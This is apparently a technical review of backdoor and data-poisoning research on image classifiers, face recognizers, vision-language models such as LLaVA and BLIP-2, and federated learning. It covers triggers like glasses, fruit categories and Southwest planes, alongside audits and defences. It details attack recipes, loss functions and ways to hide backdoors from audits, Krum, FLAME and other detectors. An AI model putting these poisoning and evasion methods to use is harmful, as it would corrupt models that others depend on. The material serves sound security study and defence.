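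These figures probably overstate the audit's accuracy somewhat. Berta and colleagues tried 100 combinations of image set, distance formula and averaging method, and they chose the formula and averaging method partly using the same models. With those choices fixed, the audit got 20 of 28 right for a dog-breed classifier and 21 of 28 for the face classifier, again using test images. Other image sets raised this to 25 for the dogs and 24 for the faces. As Berta and colleagues point out, an authority can pick the task that best suits its method. Weak results on some datasets therefore matter less here than they would for most detectors.

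The method requires the authority to know the training data and recipe, so it can't be used on companies that train on private data. Building the pool takes about a hundred times as much compute as training one model. The authority can reuse the threshold as long as the test task stays secret, because a company that recognizes the test can leave the backdoor out. A company that cuts training short to save money may fail the audit even if it hasn't planted a backdoor.

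### A company that knows the test

A company that knows how the audit works can train its backdoored model to resemble a clean one. In Berta and colleagues' version of this attack, the company first trains a clean model. It then trains the poisoned model from that starting point, with the following loss for each clean image:

loss = α × (ordinary loss) + (1 − α) × (cosine distance from the clean model's scores)

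The company leaves out the second term for poisoned images. A smaller α makes the poisoned model match the clean one more closely but also weakens the backdoor.

This attack trains the model to behave like a clean one on ordinary images, so the authority gets better results by comparing the models on unusual ones. Berta and colleagues generate these from the suspect model by searching for images that it confidently puts in a class even though its internal representation of them is far from that of a real member of the class. For the model whose "horse" class contained fruit, the search produced fruit-like pictures.

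In the hardest test, 25 of the suspect models were clean, 10 had ordinary backdoors and 15 had hidden ones. The authority had 180 models of its own, some with hidden backdoors. It classified 86% of the suspect models correctly using the generated images, compared with 74% using ordinary test images. With random pools of only 28 models, the figures were 84% and about 70%. Berta and colleagues counted only hidden backdoors that still worked at least 25% of the time, and they warn that someone may find a better way to hide a backdoor.

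The generated images are not always the best choice. For the face classifier, when the attacker did not try to hide the backdoor, using them gave the right result for 15 of 28 models, little better than guessing. Berta and colleagues suspect that the lack of adversarial training caused this.

### The objection to SODA

SODA looks for one class that stands out. Berta and colleagues argue that an attacker could defeat it by planting a backdoor in every class, so that none stands out. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding a different foreign category to each of the ten classes. SODA then classified 16 of 28 models correctly after ordinary training and 17 after adversarial training, while guessing would get about 14 right. Their own audit classified all 28 correctly, because ten backdoors change a model more than one does.

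The objection is logically sound, but the experiment only partly supports it. SODA had already done badly on models with a single foreign category, getting 15 of 28 right after ordinary training, so the nine added backdoors can't explain that result. Its performance did fall from 23 to 17 among the models with the strongest adversarial training.

The foreign categories may be part of the difficulty. Sun and colleagues designed SODA for images relabelled from one class of the task to another, and fruit belongs to none of the classes. This could explain why SODA did poorly here despite its perfect record on relabelled attributes. Neither paper tests SODA on a network with a relabelled attribute in every class. The tests of Berta and colleagues' audit are also incomplete, because every poisoned model in them had a foreign category. A few dozen relabelled green cars might change a model much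 less than 2,500 pictures of fruit would, and so be harder to detect.

### Attribute triggers in vision-language models

Vision-language models connect images with text, and some write captions for images or answer questions about them. Most backdoor research on these models still uses triggers that the attacker must add to the image. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, tests a defence against six kinds of trigger, all applied to clean images. Two attacks from 2025, however, leave the images unedited.

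The first is close to Sun and colleagues' relabelling. In *C² Attack*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) turned the image-processing part of CLIP, a model trained to match images with descriptions, into an ordinary classifier. They used a separate program to score every CIFAR-10 training image for a concept such as "engine" or "headlight", then labelled the 500 highest-scoring images (1%) "airplane". The backdoor worked on 98.6% of the test images that scored high for "engine" and on all of those that scored high for "headlight". With 50 relabelled images (0.1%), it worked on all the high-scoring test images for both concepts.

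These concepts may not be visible attributes. "Oven" also had a 100% success rate, although CIFAR-10 has no class of ovens or kitchens, so a high score for "oven" may reflect something else in the picture. In their main example, Hu and colleagues paired the concept "airplane" with the target label "airplane". Most images that score high for that concept are presumably airplanes already, so a 100% success rate would mostly reflect correct classification.

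*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes the better-documented attack, reporting dataset sizes, the poison share and the success rates for more than 20 triggers. When a picture strongly shows the chosen concept, such as a dog, the backdoored model inserts the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection" into its caption. Otherwise it describes the picture normally.

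To choose the poisoned examples, Shen and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate how strongly a picture shows a concept. They ranked the training pictures by this score and inserted the phrase into the captions of the top 1%. The table gives the results for "dog" in two models, LLaVA and BLIP-2. The poison counts are 1% of the picture-caption pairs in the training data.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Poison count | Success rate, LLaVA | Success rate, BLIP-2 |
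|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 30,000 | 300 | 100% | 83% |
| Flickr30k | 145,000 | 1,450 | 96% | 100% |
| COCO | 566,747 | about 5,670 | 100% | 96% |

Flickr8k has five captions for each photograph, so 300 pairs correspond to only about 60 different pictures.

Shen and colleagues also tried attributes more like green paint. In BLIP-2 trained on Flickr8k, again with a 1% poison share, the trigger "yellow" worked 100% of the time, "thin" 69% and "curved" 36%. The test sets were small. In their example, 30 of 1,000 pictures scored above the threshold, and a rarer attribute would leave fewer.

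The trigger is a high score from the classifier, not the presence of a dog. Dogs are common in Flickr8k, so many pictures of dogs fall below the threshold and keep their normal captions. The success rates cover only pictures above the threshold, so they don't measure how the model handles an average picture of a dog.

The backdoor carried over to other collections of photographs. BLIP-2 models trained on Flickr8k inserted the phrase for 100% of the high-scoring dog pictures in Flickr30k and 63% of those in COCO. The backdoor also made captions somewhat worse for pictures without the trigger. On these, a standard measure of agreement with human captions fell from 104.8 to 97.9 for LLaVA on Flickr8k, and from 137.8 to 118.0 on COCO.

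Somebody who only supplied data could not have carried out this attack as described, because Shen and colleagues also changed the loss. They computed one average loss for the clean pairs and another for the poisoned pairs, and multiplied the second by a factor γ before adding the two. In LLaVA on Flickr8k, the success rate depended heavily on this factor:

| γ | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
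| 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

As written, the formula gives the poisoned 1% as much total weight as the clean 99% even when γ is 1. Ordinary training would give it far less, so relabelling 1% of the captions without this weighting would probably have achieved nothing here. This may be partly because Shen and colleagues trained only the small component that connects LLaVA's image-processing part to its language model. Hu and colleagues, who retrained nine layers of CLIP's image-processing part, needed no special weighting. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) also describes a backdoor with semantic triggers that works through poisoned data alone.

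## Glasses, sunglasses and other accessories as triggers

Unlike a car's green paint, glasses are something anyone can put on. In face recognition, where each person is a separate class, an attacker may want every wearer to be classified as the same target person. The backdoor must then work on people from every class, so the network has to learn to give the glasses more weight than the rest of the face. The green-car backdoor only required the network to learn an exception for some cars.

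Glasses hide some of the evidence for the true class. Sunglasses, for example, cover the eyes, which makes the wearer harder to recognize and so should make the backdoor easier to learn.

### Glasses pasted on and glasses worn

Chen and colleagues tested both digitally added and real glasses. Their dataset had about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They pasted one internet picture of black-framed reading glasses and one of purple sunglasses, each in three sizes, onto faces and labelled the edited faces as a randomly chosen target person. With medium-sized glasses of either kind, 57 poisoned images (just under 0.01% of the training set) made the attack succeed around 90% of the time.

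They edited the test images in the same way, so the glasses were always the same picture. This makes the trigger closer to a pixel pattern than to a natural attribute. The tiny share of poisoned images is also a little misleading, because each training pass drew 90 images of each person. If the target had about 470 photographs, the average number, roughly a tenth of the images drawn with the target's label would have been poisoned.

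To make the poisoned images harder to spot, Chen and colleagues also blended the glasses in at 20% strength during training and at full strength only in the test. The purple sunglasses still needed only 57 poisoned images to work more than 90% of the time. The large black frames worked 7% of the time with 57 images and needed up to 577 to pass 90%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

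To test real glasses as triggers, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, first in one pair of sunglasses and then in one pair of red-framed reading glasses, which gave 50 unedited photographs. They tested each friend separately on the five photographs with a given pair. The poisoned training images were the 20 photographs of the other four friends in the same pair, plus up to 180 faces with the glasses faintly pasted on, so the network had never seen the test person's face.

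The results varied a lot between people. With sunglasses, the backdoor worked on all five photographs of two of the friends after 40 poisoned images, half of them real photographs. For the other three friends, it failed on at least one photograph even after 200 poisoned images. Reading glasses were harder to use as a trigger, though after 80 poisoned images they worked on at least one photograph of every friend. The backdoor succeeded more often when the glasses were pasted on at full strength.

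These rates are also very uncertain because there were only five test photographs for each person and pair of glasses. The experiment shows that real glasses can trigger a backdoor on a new face, but not how reliably they do so in a model trained with 40 or 200 poisoned images.

*Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) reports a similar drop in physical settings. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, an ordinary backdoor in a face recognizer worked less than 11% of the time under varied physical conditions. Building physical transformations into the attack raised the success rate to 82%.

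### Which worn objects worked

Wenger and colleagues tested real accessories on a larger scale. They used a phone to take 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, without a trigger and with each of seven objects. In the main experiments, they did not edit triggers into the training or test photographs. The test photographs were not used in training, but they showed the same volunteers and objects as the training photographs.

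The attacker relabelled photographs of all ten volunteers as the same volunteer. The table gives success rates for three network designs at a poison share of 25%. This share is high partly because the dataset is small.

| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
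| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

Earrings were the only trigger that worked poorly, and they also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, to 63% in DenseNet. This was probably not because of their size, since the tattoos were about as small and worked well. Wenger and colleagues therefore edited the photographs to test whether location mattered. When they moved the earring to the middle of the face, its success rate in VGG16 rose to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck, their rates fell to 81% and 72%. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the network's decisions also showed that it relied mostly on the face. Wenger and colleagues conclude that a trigger for face recognition has to be on the face.

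In DenseNet, sunglasses worn on the neck triggered the backdoor 100% of the time and a bandana there 95%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 82% and 64% respectively. Wenger and colleagues found that networks with off-face triggers tended to give the target label to faces without a trigger too. They think these networks had learned to associate facial features in the poisoned photographs with the target. A high success rate can therefore mean that a network gives the target label even without the trigger, so it is best read together with accuracy.

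An attacker may control the photographs of only a few people. To test this case, Wenger and colleagues added 65 public figures to the dataset and chose the target from among them, but let the attacker poison only the volunteers' photographs. The attack's success rate stayed at 97% or more with sunglasses, bandanas and tattoos, but fell to 85% with dots and 68% with tape. Presumably they tested only volunteers wearing the objects. If so, the result does not show that a public figure in the same sunglasses would also be misclassified.

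They also trained networks on images with sunglasses and bandanas pasted in, then tested them on photographs of people wearing real ones. The backdoor worked about as well as it did on pasted test images. Chen and colleagues had found that they also needed some real photographs in training, but their test was harder because it used faces the network had never seen.

### Other people's accessories

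An accessory works like a natural attribute only if other people's accessories set off the backdoor too. Chen and colleagues found that pictures of a different pair of glasses never triggered their backdoor. Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers in 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery. More than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, with headbands and hats among those that did so most often. The same 26 accessories set off the sunglasses backdoor about 20% of the time on average. Of 15 other pairs of sunglasses, only one ever set it off.

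The sunglasses backdoor was this specific because three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs. Those photographs had correct labels, so the network had to distinguish the trigger from other eyewear. When Wenger and colleagues removed the three volunteers and retrained the networks, all 15 other pairs triggered the backdoor every time, and the 26 other accessories triggered it more than half the time on average.

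An attacker can narrow a trigger by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar accessories. Adding photographs of volunteers in five other bandanas greatly reduced the accidental activations but did not eliminate them. An attacker who wants the backdoor to work for anyone wearing sunglasses would poison photographs of many different pairs of sunglasses. Correctly labelled photographs of people in sunglasses would then work against the attack, just as correctly labelled photographs of green cars do.

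*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) argues that a trigger that works for everyone is of little use to an attacker, because innocent wearers would notice the mistake and report it. In the paper's attack, the accessory is meant to work for only one person, such as an employee who wants to pass for the chief executive. The poisoned images are correctly labelled photographs of the person being impersonated, with small changes to the pixels, and they don't show the accessory. The attacker must know the network's design to compute these changes.

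Dao and colleagues tested sunglasses on five pairs of volunteers. In each pair, one person wore the sunglasses and the other was the target. With their best method and the larger pixel changes, altering 10% of the target's photographs gave success rates of 98–100%. The same method had success rates of only 10–36% in an animal classifier when the trigger was a tennis ball next to a cat. They suggest that sunglasses work better because they hide the eyes and nose, while a tennis ball leaves the cat's features visible.

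Simply adding correctly labelled photographs of the target in sunglasses failed completely for four of the five pairs but worked 82% of the time for the fifth. In that pair, the network gave the person wearing the sunglasses the target's label 26% of the time even without the added photographs. This may be because the target wore eyeglasses that resembled the sunglasses, so the network already associated similar eyewear with that person.

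### Triggers in existing photographs

Photographing volunteers takes a lot of work. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, instead looked for usable triggers in two public collections, ImageNet and Open Images. Many of these photographs show several objects, so one of a guitar may also show jeans. Relabelling such photographs can make jeans a trigger for the guitar class, or for other classes that often appear with jeans.

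Their method represents the collection as a graph, a set of points connected by lines. Each point is a kind of object, and a line connects two kinds that appear together in at least 15 photographs. The method then proceeds in three steps:

1. It looks for objects that are central in the graph. One measure, betweenness, counts how many of the shortest paths between other objects pass through a given one. For object *i*, it is the sum of σ*ⱼₖ*(*i*)/σ*ⱼₖ* over all pairs of other objects *j* and *k*, where σ*ⱼₖ* is the number of shortest paths between them and σ*ⱼₖ*(*i*) is the number that go through *i*.
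2. Among the objects connected to a candidate trigger, it looks for a large set with no lines between them. Otherwise the network might learn to associate one of these objects, rather than the trigger, with the target label.
3. It keeps photographs of these objects without the trigger as clean images, and gives the target label to photographs that also show the trigger.

Wenger and colleagues required at least five classes for each trigger, with 200 clean photographs and 50 showing the trigger in each class. They rejected triggers such as "man" or "human eye" because these could set off the backdoor by accident. Glasses and sunglasses qualified in Open Images, but the main tests used wheels, jeans and chairs from that dataset, and jeans, chain-link fences and doormats from ImageNet.

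The test images were existing, unedited photographs. The table gives average results for datasets of about ten classes in which 20% of the images were poisoned. With ten classes of 250 clean photographs each, that would be 625 poisoned photographs.

| Collection | Training data | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images | No backdoor | 79% | 0% |
| Open Images | Backdoor, without step 2 | 58% | 63% |
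| Open Images | Backdoor, with step 2 | 72% | 68% |
| ImageNet | No backdoor | 81% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Backdoor, without step 2 | 59% | 71% |
| ImageNet | Backdoor, with step 2 | 70% | 58% |

In Open Images, choosing unconnected classes improved both accuracy and the success rate. In ImageNet, it raised accuracy by 11 points but lowered the success rate by 13, so it mainly made the backdoor less noticeable.

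The success rates are well below those for the volunteers' sunglasses. Jeans vary in colour and position and may be only partly visible, whereas the volunteers all wore the same pair of sunglasses. ImageNet also doesn't list every object in a photograph, so Wenger and colleagues used another network's predictions as labels, and some of these were wrong. In the 20 photographs they checked, 14 objects were listed by mistake and 16 were missing. Some "jeans" photographs in the test may therefore have contained no jeans.

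This is still some of the better evidence for natural triggers, because the training and test photographs are real and varied. But as in the green-car experiments, the training set contained no correctly labelled photographs of the attacked classes with the trigger.

Detectors designed for pixel patterns did poorly on real objects. Neural Cleanse found the right target in 16% of the networks trained on these natural datasets. In the volunteer study, it detected a backdoor in 60% of the networks with dot stickers, 10% of those with sunglasses and none of those with bandanas. Another method, Spectral Signatures, flags training images with unusual internal representations. It found about 65% of the poisoned photographs in the natural datasets, but retraining without the flagged photographs lowered the attack's success rate by only about 4 points.

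*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a detector for accessories used as triggers, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Given a backdoored network, the detector included the correct accessory in its top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. It chooses from a fixed list of accessories, so it can't identify a trigger that isn't on the list.

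### Edited sunglasses in federated learning

In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath and colleagues also tested SABLE, their stronger attack, on the hair-colour classifier and compared it with the plain, unscaled attack. Each malicious participant had 300 faces to which the image editor MGIE had added black sunglasses.

SABLE uses the original and edited versions of the same face, *x* and *x*′. If φ is the network's last internal representation of an image, the attacker minimizes

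loss = classification loss + λ₁ × max(0, δ − ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*′)‖²) + λ₂ × (mean squared change in the parameters)

The second term penalizes the network when the two representations are closer than a margin set by δ. Since the sunglasses are the only intended difference between the images, this teaches the network to respond to them. The third term keeps the attacker's model close to the shared one, so the server is less likely to reject the update. SABLE also limits changes to the parameters that matter most for clean images.

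The table compares success rates under plain averaging and under four defences. Trimmed Mean drops extreme values of each parameter, and MultiKrum keeps the updates most similar to the others. FLAME and FilterFL try to filter out updates that contain backdoors.

| Server's method | ResNet-18, plain attack | ResNet-18, SABLE | VGG-16, plain attack | VGG-16, SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 77% | 81% | 92% | 92% |
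| Trimmed Mean | 80% | 87% | 85% | 84% |
| MultiKrum | 52% | 85% | 79% | 95% |
| FLAME | 59% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| FilterFL | 62% | 88% | 58% | 78% |

SABLE made little difference under plain averaging but helped considerably against MultiKrum and FilterFL. It sometimes noticeably reduced accuracy. With ResNet-18 and MultiKrum, accuracy was 80%, compared with 88% when only the honest participants took part.

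The same editor also made the test images, so the network may have learned partly to recognize traces of the editing, which photos of real sunglasses would not have. The volunteer study eases this concern somewhat, because backdoors trained on pasted sunglasses also worked with real ones. But that study used a different editing method and centralized training, and Herath and colleagues leave tests with real accessories to future work.

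In *Color Matters*, Herath and colleagues changed only the colour of the accessory. They made black and white versions of masks and sunglasses from the same photographs, and attacked from black hair to blond and from blond to black. They again tested on edited images. The table gives average success rates for a plain attack without a defence and for SABLE against MultiKrum.

| Accessory | Change of label | Plain, black version | Plain, white version | SABLE, black version | SABLE, white version |
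|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Black to blond | 85% | 92% | 72% | 86% |
| Mask | Blond to black | 100% | 91% | 100% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | Black to blond | 88% | 94% | 90% | 97% |
| Sunglasses | Blond to black | 97% | 93% | 98% | 95% |

White triggers worked better in all four comparisons where the target was "blond", and black triggers worked better in all four where it was "black". Most differences were between 3 and 9 points. The largest, 14 points for masks under SABLE, is unreliable because the black mask's success rate had a standard deviation of 35 points.

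Herath and colleagues conclude that an accessory works better when its colour is close to the target's hair colour. In both directions they tested, however, the accessory's contrast with the wearer's hair could also explain the result. White accessories resemble the target's blond hair, but they also stand out more against the black hair of the people being misclassified. Likewise, black accessories resemble the target's black hair and stand out more against the wearer's blond hair. Testing black and white accessories on people with brown hair, and using each colour with both target labels, would help to separate the two explanations. Dao and colleagues' experiment gives some independent support to the first explanation, because the target may have worn similar eyeglasses, but that evidence comes from only one pair of volunteers.

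## Southwest airplanes and other images from the tail of the data

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues found in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) that limiting the size of updates and adding a little random noise can largely stop model replacement in federated learning. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues responded in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) with *edge-case backdoors*, which target inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that rarely or never occur in its data.

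### Clipping and noise

The size, or norm, of an update *u* is the square root of the sum of its squared parameter changes. Norm clipping with a limit *M* replaces the update with

*u* / max(1, ‖*u*‖/*M*)

With a limit of 3, an update of norm 10 shrinks to norm 3, while an update of norm 2 stays as it is.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested this on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify the 7s of 30 chosen writers, about 300 images, as 1s. Unlike in the green-car experiment, honest participants could hold correctly labelled images from the attacked group.

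The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the limit on an update's norm. To replace the shared model, one participant among 30 must multiply its update by about 30, so under a limit of 3 the update can have a norm of only 0.1 before scaling. The attacker can stay within that norm by using *projected gradient descent*, which means training as usual and moving its model back to the permitted distance whenever it gets too far from the shared one.

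In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2, so a limit of 3 hardly affected accuracy on ordinary digits. That limit stopped the backdoor even with an attacker in every round. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but worked better when the server also added noise to the model.

### What counts as a rare input

Wang and colleagues define rarity through the probability distribution of inputs, *P*. A set of labelled examples is a *p-edge-case set* if

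*P*(*x*) ≤ *p* for every input *x* in the set,

where *p* is small but greater than zero. The labels can be anything the attacker likes. They exclude *p* = 0 because inputs from entirely outside the distribution are easier to detect.

Any exact arrangement of pixels is extremely improbable, so for photographs the definition is only useful with an estimate of how densely the data cover different kinds of image. An attacker can get one from a trained network:

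1. Run ordinary images through the network and record each image's representation φ(*x*), a list of values from near the end of the network.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these lists, with as many bell-shaped clusters as there are classes. The estimated density is the sum of π*ⱼ* × *N*(φ(*x*); μ*ⱼ*, Σ*ⱼ*) over all clusters *j*, where π*ⱼ* is a cluster's weight, μ*ⱼ* its centre and Σ*ⱼ* its spread.
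3. Calculate the density for each candidate image and keep those with low values.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits from old Swedish church records, which had much lower densities than digits from a standard test set. They chose their airplane photographs by hand, on the grounds that CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest Airlines planes. A kind of image missing from a dataset could be very rare or outside the distribution, and Dao and colleagues describe edge-case images as out-of-distribution. But a Southwest plane has a correct label in CIFAR-10, "airplane", unlike the fruit in Berta and colleagues' experiment.

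### Planes labelled as trucks

In the main image experiment, the attribute trigger was Southwest's livery and the target label was "truck". Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs, shrank them to CIFAR-10's size and used 196 for training and 49 for testing. Adding three rotated copies of each gave 784 training and 196 test images. The 49 separate test photographs make for a much better test than the three green cars.

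They divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 200 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. Training started from a VGG-9 network that was already 78% accurate. In most tests, one attacker took part in every tenth round.

The weakest attacker, called black-box, could change only its local data and trained like everyone else. It mixed planes labelled "truck" with ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Too few planes gave a weak backdoor, and Wang and colleagues report that using only planes also worked badly. All their attacks did well when planes made up more than half of the mixture. In the preprint's appendix, however, they report that a set of only rare images worked slightly better for the planes, but the heading there refers to the digit and text experiments, so they may have meant the digits.

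The two stronger, white-box attackers used projected gradient descent to keep their models close to the shared one. One of them also scaled up its update, as in model replacement. The table gives the outcome for the planes. Wang and colleagues plot success over 500 rounds but do not list final rates in a table.

| Server's method | What it does | Attacker who changes only data | Attacker who controls training |
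|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Shrinks large updates | Slowed, but succeeds | Succeeds |
| RFA | Uses a geometric median, which outliers affect less than an average | Slowed, but succeeds | Succeeds |
| Multi-Krum | Keeps the updates closest to the others | Fails | Succeeds |
| Krum | Keeps only the one update closest to the others | Fails | Succeeds |

Training on mislabelled planes produces a large change in the black-box attacker's model, so Krum and Multi-Krum discard the update. Clipping shrinks the attacker's updates but still lets them through, and they add up over many rounds. But Krum can help a white-box attacker, because if it picks the poisoned update, that update alone determines the new model.

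The white-box attackers had considerable advantages. Wang and colleagues tuned the permitted distance separately for different defences, lowering it, for example, from 2 to 0.1 or less when the attacker also scaled its update. To do this, a real attacker would have to know or guess which defence the server uses. Wang and colleagues say they do not claim their attacks can defeat every defence.

The black-box attack still made progress with only one attacker every 100 rounds, though more slowly. It worked better in a wider version of the network, which has more spare parameters for learning an exception.

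### When honest participants have the same planes

In the experiments described so far, no honest participant had images of Southwest planes. Wang and colleagues then gave some of these images, labelled "airplane", to randomly chosen honest participants and repeated the black-box attack. The counts in the table are based on the assumption that they divided up all 784 training images.

| Planes held by honest participants | Honest participants with planes | Poisoned planes | Clean planes | Group-relative rate |
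|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 784 | 0 | No finite value |
| 50% | About 2% | 392 | 392 | 100% |
| 90% | About 5% | 78 | 706 | 11% |

The backdoor became weaker as honest participants received more of the planes. The same happened in all five of Wang and colleagues' tasks, which also covered digits, larger photographs and two kinds of text. They attribute the weakening to honest participants training on correctly labelled planes, which erases part of the backdoor. Even so, they describe the attack with an even split as "still relatively strong".

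This is the most direct evidence so far that clean examples of the attacked group weaken a backdoor, but it doesn't show by how much, because each plane given to an honest participant was taken from the attacker. The number of poisoned planes falls by 90% between the first and last rows, which would probably weaken the backdoor even if nobody had a correctly labelled plane.

One of the text experiments separates the two effects better. The attacker wanted a next-word predictor to complete sentences about Athens with negative words, and had 100 copies of one such sentence. Wang and colleagues gave the honest participants 40,000 or 72,000 copies of the same sentence with a positive ending, apparently without taking any from the attacker. The attack still became weaker, so the correct examples must have had some effect of their own.

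The attacker still faced fewer correct examples than these totals would imply. The 40,000 sentences were spread among 80,000 participants, and only ten took part in each round. In ten rounds, the model would learn from about 50 correct copies, while the attacker trained once on all 100 of its own. The attacker had a smaller advantage of the same kind with the planes. The attacker took part in every tenth round, while an honest participant was picked about once every 20 rounds, so each poisoned plane was used in training about twice as often as each clean one.

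In centralized training, each image normally appears once per pass, so a model trained on equal numbers of poisoned and clean planes would see both equally often. That would probably make the attack harder than it was in the federated experiment. The experiment therefore doesn't show what fraction of a group's images a data supplier would have to poison for the attack to work.

The attacker's exclusive access to the backdoor images helps explain why Wang and colleagues reached such a different conclusion from Sun, Kairouz and colleagues. Both groups attacked classifiers of EMNIST digits by labelling 7s as 1s. Honest participants in the Sun study could hold correctly labelled 7s by the same writers, whereas the 7s in the Wang study came from Swedish church records that no honest participant had. The attacks differed in other ways too, but part of the edge-case attack's strength comes from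 again giving the attacker images that no one else has.

### From adversarial examples to backdoors

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, computed to make a finished model misclassify it. Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that, under certain conditions, a network with adversarial examples can also be given a backdoor through a small change to its parameters. The conditions are:

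- The network is fully connected and uses ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. Each layer's weight matrix has a norm of at most 1, so no layer can lengthen its input.
- For every rare input *x*, there is a change ε(*x*), with norm below ε, that makes the network give the attacker's label.
- At some layer, the lists of values that enter it are linearly independent across all the rare and ordinary inputs. In other words, no input's list is a weighted sum of the others.

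Let *a*(*x*) be the list of values that enters this layer for input *x*, and *W* the layer's weights. The attacker looks for new weights *W*′ that satisfy two equations:

*W*′*a*(*x*) = *W a*(*x*) for every ordinary input

*W*′*a*(*x*) = *W a*(*x* + ε(*x*)) for every rare input

Linear independence guarantees a solution. The later layers don't change, so they process each rare input as if it were its own adversarial example, and the network outputs the attacker's label. Ordinary inputs get exactly the same output as before. The smallest solution satisfies

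‖*W*′ − *W*‖ ≤ ε√*k* / ρ

where *k* is the number of rare inputs and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the lists *a*(*x*). This value is close to zero when the lists are almost dependent. Four times as many rare inputs would double the bound if ρ stayed the same.

The lower bound comes from subtracting the two equations. For any rare input *x* and ordinary input *x*′, the proof gives

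‖*W*′ − *W*‖ ≥ ‖*W*[*a*(*x* + ε(*x*)) − *a*(*x*)]‖ / ‖*a*(*x*) − *a*(*x*′)‖

This expression follows from the proof, though the printed theorem has a slightly different numerator. The denominator is the distance between the network's representations of the rare and the ordinary input. If these are almost identical, the attacker must change the weights a lot to give the two inputs different labels. Halving the distance doubles the minimum change. Inputs far from all ordinary data may need only a small change, which is easier to get past a limit on update size.

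This fits Dai and Li's finding that honest training on ordinary cars erodes a backdoor triggered by cars beside striped walls. But the theorem gives only a lower bound on the change an attack needs, so it doesn't prove that a small change is always enough for rare inputs. It also covers only backdoors built from the two equations above. The independence condition is demanding too, because the layer needs at least as many inputs as there are examples, which for CIFAR-10's training set would mean more than 50,000. The VGG-9 network in the experiment is convolutional, and its final layer has 512 inputs.

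Wang and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a network agrees with a given labelling function on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. This is a worst-case result, and a detector could still work well on the networks people actually train.

### Honest participants with unusual data

Krum and Multi-Krum stop the black-box attacker because its update looks unusual, but an honest participant's update can look unusual too. To test whether the defenses also exclude honest participants, Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest planes between the attacker and ten honest participants and recorded whose updates the server used. Krum never used an update from any of these eleven. Multi-Krum used some from the ten honest participants, mainly when several of them took part in the same round, but far fewer than from other participants.

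Random noise had a similar drawback. Adding enough noise defended the model against the black-box attack but lowered accuracy on ordinary images. As the noise increased, accuracy fell more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on CIFAR-10's own airplanes.

In another experiment, 91 honest participants took part in every round. One of them had 588 extra photographs of planes from another airline, WOW, correctly labelled. An attacker with photographs of Southwest planes labelled "truck" took part in 50 rounds in a row. Wang and colleagues measured fairness by the *accuracy parity ratio*, the model's lowest accuracy on any participant's data divided by its highest. Accuracies of 30% and 90%, for example, would give a ratio of one third.

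Krum kept the backdoor's success rate low, but it also rejected the participant with the WOW planes. The model then failed to recognize those planes, and the ratio was low. Without a defence, the ratio was higher, but the backdoor succeeded.

Krum makes this trade-off look especially bad because it uses one update per round and discards the rest. With 92 participants, any one of them would seldom have much influence, even if its data were ordinary. Multi-Krum rejects only a few updates per round, so its treatment of the ten honest participants is better evidence of a general problem. A server that receives only parameters cannot directly distinguish a rare image with a false label from a rare image with a true one.

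### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Later tests give conflicting results on how well defences work against edge-case attacks. BackFed, a benchmark by Dao and colleagues, and *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) both use ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of them malicious. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Server's method | Dao and colleagues | Obioma and colleagues |
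|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47% | 90% |
| Norm clipping | 47% | Not tested |
| Multi-Krum | 35% | 84% |
| FoolsGold | 15% | 74% |
| DeepSight | 50% | 47% |
| FLAME | 58% | 14% |
| Robust learning rate | 3% | 3% |
| FeRA | Not tested | 1% |

The largest disagreement is over FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates and discards the outliers. In Dao and colleagues' test, FLAME caught only 7% of the malicious updates, and about 97% of the updates it discarded were benign. This may be why the attack did better with FLAME than with no defence.

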